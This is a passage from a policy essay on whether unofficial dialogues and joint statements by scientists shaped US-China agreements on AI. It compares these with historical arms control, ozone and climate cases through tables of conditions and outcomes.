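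Governments that do not approve a report line by line have less influence over its findings but are also less committed to them. The United States has not accepted any sentence of the UN panel's report and can dismiss all of it. With a right of approval, however, it could have weakened or delayed the text.

Governments still limit what these scientists can write, mainly by deciding what to ask them. The Assembly's resolution confines the UN panel to non-military matters, so it cannot discuss autonomous weapons, which might be the hardest subject for rival states. The panel also may not prescribe policy. Its co-chairs defended this restriction by arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The secretary-general, António Guterres, who was under no such restriction, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The panel came close to making a recommendation when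 it called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, states and scientists. The UN, which had created the panel, was likely to welcome this idea.

No government had set the terms for the scientists who met in London that April, so they could ask for a legal compact, but governments did not have to respond. The UN panel could not have made that request, although its report was on the agenda of an intergovernmental meeting before anyone had started writing it. Scientists who belong to both groups can use the assessment to establish the facts and the joint statement to say what governments should do. Officials who dislike the demands may then distrust the assessment, and their suspicion would probably fall first on Bengio, who has signed all the dialogue statements.

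Agreement among many experts can also make a text bland. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He concedes that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. The omission may therefore matter less than he fears, unless lawmakers copy the definition on its own.

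### A consensus without governments

Some researchers would rather not depend on governments to convene them. Bommasani, who also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, wants scientists to form a consensus about what the evidence means at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He considers this a separate task from gathering the evidence and summarising it. In his view the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence well, but its writers already need many months and should not take on forming a consensus too. He thinks the AI summits are too political for that task. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke there about threats to humanity, and in 2025 her successor, J. D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

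Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS begin with small trials that borrow from the IPCC's methods. He expects critics to object that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus, and answers that a consensus can include a clear account of what remains in dispute. He admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and would manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those the conference uses when reviewing papers.

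He made the proposal before the UN panel existed, and the panel now does part of what he wanted. A conference could still be useful because it would involve thousands of researchers instead of 40. But the more people have to agree, the less the text is likely to contain, as with the Asilomar principles of 2017. Governments also would not have asked for the result and could ignore it.

### What has changed in law and policy

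The best evidence so far of the International AI Safety Report's influence concerns how lawmakers classify risks. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among policy experts without attributing remarks to individuals. Participants said that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, draw on the report. They also said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and shape how China tracks incidents.

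This would be a real but modest achievement. Two rival countries that sort incidents in the same way can compare them. But California had commissioned its own report and would probably have passed much the same law without the international one, and shared categories are only weak evidence that the scientists changed what Chinese officials wanted to regulate. Neither example involves restraining one country for the sake of another.

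The other two projects have not yet produced anything comparable. The Singapore contributors hope to guide research funding, but it is too early to know whether any funder has followed their list. The UN panel's members began their terms only in February 2026. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, for the Dialogue's second session in New York that May. Its members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has not yet asked the Dialogue to meet again after New York.

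## What governments have agreed on AI, and the part scientists played

Since 2023 governments have concluded two treaties about AI, neither of which includes both the United States and China. The two countries have also made several political commitments together.

| Agreement | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political | Joined | Joined |
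| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Binding once in force | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political | Joined | Joined |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Binding once in force | Not signed | Ratified |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Political | Joined | Joined |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Political and spoken | Described it publicly | Has published no text |

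### The two treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party decides how to apply these principles to private companies, and the convention does not cover national defence. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including Britain, Japan and Israel, but only the European Union had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states, to enter into force.

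China's treaty sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterwards and that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership. In November China became the first member to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). A Chinese spokesman was still talking about preparations to set up the organisation, so the agreement was almost certainly not yet in force. The organisation's main purpose is to help poorer countries develop and use AI, and its published aims would not limit what members may build.

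Scientists from rival states had no traceable part in either treaty. Officials from Europe and allied countries, including the United States, negotiated the convention without China. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the Shanghai organisation in July 2025, the same month the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai. But the scientists wanted a body to coordinate standards and verification, while Li proposed his to spread the benefits of AI.

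### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to cooperate on research into the risks. The statement from the first of the scientists' dialogues came out the day before the summit opened, too late to change the text, which diplomats had already negotiated. The one-sentence statement on extinction, published that May, is more likely to have had an influence, because Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit about a week later. But Sunak had met the heads of the leading AI companies before that statement appeared, and very few of its signatories were Chinese.

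Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI. Their delegations met once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this statement was not a formal agreement. Neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

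Official talks then stopped until 2026. On 7 April that year, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point. Five weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its purpose would be to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

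In September, at a summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the two leaders met, and the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

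The latest promise is the least clear. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the second, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A drone that picked out and destroyed a single tank on its own would break the first version but probably not the second.

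Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)), and Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. Xi did call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Calls for human control were already standard in Chinese statements. The closing statement of a government conference in Shanghai that July had asked for AI that "always remains under human control" (Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

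### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

If an unofficial dialogue influenced these promises, it was most likely the Track II dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since 2019. Few AI scientists take part. The two teams meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, which later hosted the scientists' meeting in Venice.

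Most participants are former officials and security scholars. Ryan Hass handled China policy in the Obama White House, and R. David Edelman, another former American official, spent years in a UN expert group on cybersecurity. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, whose founding chair is Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed three of the scientists' statements. The group works more like Paul Doty's in the 1960s than like the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Many of the same people have met for years, with little publicity, and they have not tried to collect signatures.

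Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official talks of May 2024, describes what the two teams thought they had achieved. They agreed that weapons using AI should obey the laws of war and remain under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They had worked discreetly, partly to help "lay a path" for their governments to deal with each other directly.

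They also began a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they took up six terms, including "autonomy", "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". They placed their governments' published definitions side by side rather than trying to write shared ones, which shows a negotiator where the other side will object. The leaders have been less careful about vocabulary. After the September summit, the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

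The sentence that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima closely matches what the two teams had already agreed. The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the statement, but nobody has published a memorandum or recollection that connects the two. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human in the loop for such decisions, so if the dialogue changed anyone's mind, it was in Beijing, where the evidence is least accessible. The statement may instead have come from official contacts. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing it. Hass, who calls those talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), would probably disagree.

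Members of the dialogue make modest claims for it. Edelman says that a Track II cannot have more access than official talks. He hopes only that it contributes better ideas than officials would otherwise have, since they have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of each question. He thinks the format also works because governments have "total deniability" about the results. That makes its influence very hard to prove, because a government that borrows an idea has no reason to admit it.

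The incident channel may be a second trace of scientists' influence. On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian proposed communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents and warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Four months later the two governments agreed on such a mechanism. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar proposal in the same week, and rival governments have set up hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis, so an official who wanted an easy summit result could have thought of one without help.

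### Requests and outcomes

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked for more than the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did. The table compares their main requests with what governments have adopted.

| Request | What governments adopted | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models (Oxford, 2023) | No international agreement; China requires registration at home | China's rules began earlier, to control information online |
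| Red lines for dangerous capabilities (Beijing, 2024; Shanghai, 2025) | Nothing | |
| Market access only for countries that pass an audit (Beijing, 2024) | Nothing | |
| Safety authorities that coordinate with each other (Venice, 2024) | A network of AI safety institutes, November 2024, without China | Governments had announced the plan that May |
| Incident reporting and emergency plans (Venice, 2024) | The US-China incident channel, September 2026 | AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer |
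| Safety cases before release (Venice, 2024) | No international agreement | |
| International funds for verification research (Venice, 2024) | Nothing | |
| US-China coordination against criminals and terrorists (London, 2026) | The subject Bessent named for the official dialogue | Claude Mythos, announced the same month |
| Early access to new models for vetted defenders (London, 2026) | No agreement; Washington restricted foreign access | |
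| A legal compact on release thresholds (London, 2026) | No international agreement | |

Several governments have acted together in ways that partly match three of these requests, but in each case something else is at least as likely as the scientists to be the cause. The clearest example is the network of institutes, because governments had announced their plan for it four months before the Venice meeting.

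The London request came closer in time to the government position it matches, but the scientists and the governments were reacting to the same alarm about AI hacking. The treasury secretary's similar view a few weeks later therefore shows mainly that both he and the scientists had followed the news.

Governments moved away from the scientists' position on access for defenders. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own software, and by July about 150 in 15 countries were taking part. None was Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the American government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to a safer version of it. It later lifted the order for the safer version, but in July it still limited the most capable version to approved American users.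 Software in Chinese hospitals has flaws too, and criminals who exploit them may also attack other countries.

Governments also took up none of the requests that would have placed cross-border limits on their own companies' models. The incident channel and the talks about criminals require neither country to give anything up.

### Prepared ground, or leaders' own reasons

People who took part in the unofficial talks can argue that they helped prepare for official ones. For two years after the Geneva meeting, the governments held no formal talks on AI risks, while the private ones went on. Concordia AI has counted twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West. When Mythos frightened both governments in 2026, officials could draw on subjects that experts had already discussed. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had recommended in 2024 that governments talk about human oversight of military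 AI, attacks on hospitals and electricity grids, and the release of dangerous germs. Two of the three are close to what Bessent later described. This sequence fits Haas's theory of how experts gain influence.

Scientists' reports had also reached Chinese policy circles. Just before the Beijing summit, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that general-purpose AI was advancing rapidly and that managing it had become a global problem. The essay also gave Mythos as an example, and Mythos had made the report's argument much easier to make.

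The other reading is that the leaders acted for their own reasons. Each wanted something to show from a series of summits, and Bessent counted the Shenzhen understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead. That explanation is self-serving, but Bessent also describes AI as a contest. In the interview about Shenzhen, he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days earlier, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

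Washington and Beijing would probably have made much the same promises at about the same time without the unofficial talks. If the talks had mattered a great deal, the official promises should resemble the specific proposals made in them, but they mostly resemble the obvious ones. Any official who saw what Mythos could do would worry about criminals, and rival governments usually set up a hotline first. The nuclear sentence is the exception, since the teams had worked towards it for years, but it repeated existing American policy. The judgement that the talks made little difference deserves at most moderate confidence, because the meetings are confidential and recent, and historians needed decades and Russian archives to see what Doty's group may have done.

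### American objections to a deal

Some American policymakers see China itself as the main danger from AI. Jay Kimmel, a former diplomat who now works on AI safety, summarised their case before the September summit. They think Beijing gives up little in direct talks and gains from long ones, because negotiations delay changes it would dislike. They also say that China has been slow to keep earlier commitments on trade and hacking, and that its companies copy American models and publish powerful ones for anyone to download.

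Ambiguous wording is another problem. Xi speaks of AI that is "secure and controllable", which could mean safe for its users or safe from foreign interference. In 2015 he and President Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. Whether a theft broke the promise depended on its intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge, and the promise did not last.

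Kimmel also lists the ways talks break down. China suspended several dialogues, including one on climate change, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The next year, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. The new AI incident channel could fail in the same way during a crisis.

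Kimmel thinks a treaty is unlikely soon, but does not conclude that talks are pointless. Some campaigners propose a deal in which both countries would declare their computing power and pause the training of new models by 2029. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see such plans as a covert way to hold it back. China is building up its nuclear arsenal instead of accepting limits while it is behind, and Kimmel expects it to take a similar attitude to AI.

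Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people active in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly everything. The survey is weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, all from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, but the gap casts some doubt on the idea that unofficial dialogues prepare the way for agreements between governments. The participants may have learned that the Chinese are more flexible than officials believe, or they may have spent their time with the most flexible ones.

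### Safety in parallel, without a treaty

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) proposes a way to cooperate that does not depend on trust. Each country would make its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and private experts would meet to compare what they had learned about dangerous capabilities and how to test for them. A binding agreement would be welcome but not necessary.

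Sheehan sees two benefits. The first is technical, since a catastrophe caused by a badly tested model could cross borders. He would share knowledge selectively, because some of it makes a model more capable as well as safer. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The second benefit is that each side would know more about the other. An American official cannot verify a Chinese colleague's promise to test for some danger, but can usually tell from a few hours of questions whether the colleague has thought seriously about it. Without that knowledge, each government will assume that the other is racing ahead without precautions. Sheehan would walk away if China offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because he doubts that anyone does such work well as a concession.

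MacCarthy and Schonander take the same approach further. They propose that the two countries exchange testing methods and leave treaties, chips and open-source policy out of the talks. In July 2026 they wrote that even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, though without the red lines, so the pessimists were partly wrong about how quickly agreement would come.

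Parallel action works best when a country gains by moving alone. The United States would have benefited from cutting CFCs by itself, and it lost little by giving up germ weapons before anyone else did. Testing a model for flaws before criminals find them is similar. Slowing down is different, as the AI companies' employees argued in July, and exchanging test methods would not persuade either country to slow down alone. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and says that governments would then need to adapt quickly. They could do so only if someone had already worked out how to check compliance. The seismologists spent nearly two decades on that problem before diplomats began to negotiate a complete test ban.

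## What distinguished the statements that mattered

Seven conditions might explain why some of these efforts ended in agreements and others did not. Three concern the scientists: whether the signatories could reach leaders on both sides, asked for something narrow enough for lawyers to write as a rule, and stayed in contact for years. The other four concern governments: whether leaders were already inclined to agree, whether someone knew how to check compliance, whether governments had little to lose by giving up the weapon or activity in question, and whether a shock or public pressure forced them to address the subject.

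| Case | Outcome (1–5) | Years | Access to leaders | Leaders inclined | Narrow request | Verification | Low price | Shock or pressure | Lasting contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | 5 | 8 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1996 test ban | 4 | 41 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Missile defence | 5 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
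| Biological weapons | 4 | 13 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Genetic engineering | 2 | 2 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Ozone | 5 | 12 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Climate | 4 | 7 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | 3 | 6 | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Advanced AI | 3 | under 1 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |

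### The reasons for the ratings

Outcomes are scored from 1 (nothing happened) to 5 (a binding agreement that its parties keep). Three treaties score 5. The Soviet Union broke the missile treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, and producers in eastern China broke the ozone rules, but neither violation ended the limits. The 1996 test ban scores 4 because it needs nine more ratifications to enter into force. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 4 because the Soviet Union cheated, and the climate convention scores 4 because it is binding but requires no cuts. The biologists' 1974 statement led to national rules. Governments have adopted only guiding principles on autonomous weapons and political commitments on advanced AI.

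The years in each case are counted from a joint statement: the 1955 manifesto for both test bans, the 1959 Pugwash statement for biological weapons, the biologists' 1974 letter for recombinant DNA, the WMO's 1975 statement for ozone, and the 1985 Villach statement for climate change. Nobody issued a joint declaration on missile defence, so its eight years are counted from private conversations in 1964. The count starts in 2013 for autonomous weapons and in 2023 for advanced AI.

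Scientists had good access to governments on both sides in only three cases. Doty's group and the Soviet academicians could each reach their own governments on missile defence. Velikhov advised Gorbachev on nuclear testing while American seismologists lobbied Congress. The IPCC gave climate scientists from both blocs an official audience. Before 1963 the Soviet members of Pugwash were better placed than the Western ones, who had little political power compared with grass-roots movements, according to Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*. Meselson could write to Kissinger about germ weapons, but there is no sign of a Soviet counterpart. The biologists at Asilomar could reach Western funders, though Guest and colleagues count only twelve participants from countries that were not American allies. Ozone chemists had supporters in Washington but few in Moscow. The letters on autonomous weapons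 went to the press, and the AI dialogues have better access to Beijing than to Washington.

When scientists succeeded, leaders were usually already inclined to agree. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a test-ban treaty by the summer of 1963, and the nuclear powers wanted one in the mid-1990s, when they needed votes to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement with Washington. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons, and the NIH had its advisory committee before the Asilomar conference. The Americans were willing to act on CFCs when the European Community was not, while on climate the Europeans were willing and the Americans were not. The main military powers reject binding rules on autonomous weapons. Washington and Beijing will talk about AI accidents and criminal use of AI, but not about limits on their own models.

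Drafters could easily write rules that stopped tests, capped interceptors, halved the use of named gases or required an air lock for a given experiment. The ban on germ weapons is harder to apply because it depends on the purpose of the work. The Toronto target of a 20 per cent cut gave a clear number but left open which activities would be cut back. States still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The AI requests vary in precision, from red lines that depend on the word "unduly" to the screening of DNA orders, which would be easy to write into law.

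The activities that scientists sought to limit differed in how easily others could detect them. Instruments abroad could detect nuclear explosions in the air, and a seismic network now covers underground ones. Satellites could watch missile sites, and air samples reveal CFCs. Nobody could check for germ weapons. Funding agencies could check their own grant holders but not companies or military laboratories. Governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel statistics, but their estimates for other greenhouse gases are less reliable. With autonomous weapons and AI models, the forbidden feature may be a few lines of software, which would be hard to detect.

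States gave up little in the 1963 test ban, because underground testing stayed legal, and little in the 1972 treaties, because missile defences hardly worked and a nuclear power had little use for biological weapons. Biologists who paused recombinant DNA research lost some months of work, and the United States expected the benefits of cutting CFCs to far exceed the costs. The 1996 test ban required a somewhat larger sacrifice, since American opponents worried about warheads they could no longer test. Limits on greenhouse gases, autonomous weapons and frontier AI would require states to give up more, because nearly every economic activity emits greenhouse gases, armies want autonomous weapons, and both leading governments see frontier AI as a source of wealth and military power.

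Von Hippel told a Pugwash meeting in 2025 that politicians are more likely to listen if the public is engaged. Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis, the ozone hole, and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos all got leaders' attention. Elsewhere, public pressure was weaker or one-sided. Campaigners pushed for the 1996 test ban for years without a crisis to draw leaders' attention. Americans protested against missile sites while Soviet citizens could not, and the dead sheep in Utah embarrassed only the American government. The hot summer of 1988 drew attention to climate change only temporarily. The campaign against autonomous weapons is harder because a war is showing how useful they are. Biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA before the public had heard of it.

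The scientists in Pugwash, Doty's group, the biological study group, the Geneva seismology group and the climate network that began at Villach worked together for years. Ozone scientists also worked together on successive assessments, at first without Soviet colleagues. Asilomar lasted four days, and people who sign an open letter don't have to meet at all. The AI scientists' dialogues began in 2023 and take a few days a year.

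### Price and verification

In six of the nine cases, governments accepted roughly the kind of restraint that scientists had asked for. The exceptions are climate, autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Four conditions were at least partly present in all six successes: scientists had access to governments, leaders were willing to act, the request was narrow, and governments had to give up little. Climate scientists had as much access as the physicists who opposed missile defence, as well as some willing leaders and a numerical target. They lacked only the last condition entirely, because they were asking governments to give up a lot. That condition is the only one that was at least partly present in every success and missing in every failure.

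Adding up the conditions works less well. If "yes" counts as one and "partly" as a half, climate scores 4 out of 7, the same as genetic engineering and just below biological weapons at 4.5. The 1963 test ban and missile defence each score 6.5, advanced AI scores 3, and autonomous weapons 0.5. A campaign can apparently have most things in its favour and still fail because what it wants governments to give up is too valuable.

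States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had no verification, so verification was not necessary for a signature, but it may have been necessary for compliance. The three treaties rated 5 all had workable verification, while the Convention was the one treaty that a superpower broke on a vast scale. With only one such violation, the pattern is suggestive at best.

Rules on genetic engineering were agreed without a public shock or long contact between scientists, but they did not require any government to trust a rival. All the arms treaties came after years of contact. The climate convention did too, yet it set no binding limits on emissions. Contact was therefore not sufficient, and it probably helps mainly when governments already find an agreement's demands tolerable.

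The ratings of how much governments sacrificed may be circular, because anything they have given up tends to look like a small loss afterwards. For germ weapons, the evidence predates the decision, since Meselson called them useless between nuclear powers seven months before Nixon renounced them. The Americans had also learned to test underground before they gave up testing in the air. The rating for missile defence is less certain, because Kosygin was still arguing for such systems in 1967.

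A government's willingness to accept a limit depends partly on what it believes it would lose, and scientists seem to have had the most influence on that belief. American physicists told their Soviet colleagues that an attacker could defeat a missile defence cheaply, so giving it up meant losing less. Chemists showed that continuing to use CFCs did harm nobody had accounted for. Seismologists helped in a different way, by making cheating easier to catch.

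### Do leaders' interests explain everything?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still conclude that the scientists hardly mattered, because leaders sign what suits them and joint statements merely accompany the decision. The two most informative columns, price and willing leaders, do describe governments rather than the statements. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* makes a strong case of this kind by comparing the ozone and climate agreements, since American policy on each followed American costs and benefits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before the technical problem of enforcing it matters.

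Some agreements also needed no declaration by scientists. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft made threatening passes over the other side's ships. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political publicity. The navy chiefs signed it in May 1972, at the same Moscow summit as the missile treaty.

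The American and Soviet navies promised to avoid collisions, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, and give notice of dangerous exercises. The Federation of American Scientists notes that none of this affected the size or weapons of either fleet. In 1985 the American navy secretary said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, officers met every year to review complaints, and at one review in the 1980s a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the agreement and promised to punish him. Zhang's *Beyond Competition* is more critical of the agreement. It cites American records that suggest each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in a way that suited its own strategy, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing it.

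The accord met every condition in the table that does not involve scientists. Both governments wanted it, the rules were specific, each captain could see what the other did, it cost almost nothing, and collisions had frightened people. This is good evidence that these conditions can produce an agreement without scientists. But sailors could see the danger of collisions for themselves, whereas strontium-90 in milk and the thinning of the ozone layer were invisible, so leaders could not have wanted to prevent either before scientists had measured it.

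Another weakness of the interests-only view is that it predicts far more treaties than exist. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the fact that two rivals who both build weapons often end up where they began, only poorer, so both would gain from a limit. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom agree on one, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may also reveal the other's weaknesses, and often no arrangement can reassure the first without endangering the second.

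Coe and Vaynman argue that the great powers limited battleships in the 1920s, but not armies or aircraft, because spies could watch a battleship being built for years and nobody needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections of its other forces, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile plants "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same at home. Although the two sides had shared interests for years, the treaty of 1987 became possible only once negotiators had agreed to inspect a single factory with a sensor that revealed nothing about the permitted missiles. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly concludes that mutual interest can be insufficient because an agreement has to balance openness against secrecy.

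This still leaves a role for scientists, but mostly as designers of instruments, often employed by governments, and less as signatories of appeals. Participants have claimed a much larger role. A slide presentation at ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, quotes a draft report of September 1972 in which Mikhail Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the treaties on testing, missile defence and biological weapons. He was writing to the leadership of the Soviet Academy about a movement in which he was prominent, so he had reason to overstate its influence.

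The interests of rival states explain fairly well whether and when they signed agreements, but explain the terms less well. Nixon might easily have kept synthetic toxins without Meselson's paper. Governments already had an interest in protecting the ozone layer, but they did nothing about CFCs until chemists explained the danger.

### What nine cases cannot settle

With seven conditions and nine cases, many explanations will fit. The cases are not independent, since Pugwash took part in four of them and the ozone negotiators helped to design the climate panel. Anyone who rates the conditions also already knows how each case ended. Changing one rating can matter a great deal. If giving up CFCs was as expensive as European producers said in 1986, ozone becomes a success with a high cost, and cost no longer neatly separates the successes from the failures.

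Famous cases are also over-represented, and some dialogues that led to no agreement may have had willing leaders and required only small concessions too. The results are best treated as a reason to look first at the size of the concessions and at verification.

### Three possible agreements on AI

The AI row in the main table combines requests that have little in common, so it is more useful to rate three possible agreements between the United States and China separately.

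| Condition | Human control of nuclear launch | Action against misuse by non-state actors | Limits on training frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Leaders inclined | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow request | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Verification | No | Partly | Partly |
| Low price | Yes | Partly | No |
| Shock or pressure | No | Yes | Partly |
| Lasting contact | Yes | Yes | Partly |

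In all three cases, the Chinese signatories are closer to their government than the American ones are to theirs. Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear launch in a single sentence, after the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed it for years. No recent accident has frightened anyone into going further. Leaders would give up little by agreeing, because few want to hand the decision to a machine. Nobody could inspect a rival's launch system, so a binding version would lack verification, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. But states would probably be less tempted to cheat, because an automatic retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, which removes much of the reason to build one in secret.

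Misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists is the subject that comes closest to combining a shock, willing leaders and years of discussion. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from 2024 or earlier, and a central American one, Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Governments that recognize the same danger may also still disagree about the rules. A duty to screen DNA orders would be easy to write, and one government could test the other's compliance by placing suspicious orders with suppliers in that country. A duty to keep dangerous models away from criminals would be harder, because many Chinese developers publish models that anyone can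 download, and withholding them would be a real sacrifice.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written a full draft of the most ambitious kind of agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Their draft limits training by the number of calculations:

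- above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring;
- below 10²², they need neither.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that located existing AI chips, tracked new ones, and put any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips. Because better algorithms make a model more capable with the same computing power, the coalition would also forbid some research, which is a broader rule than the cap on calculations, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce it.

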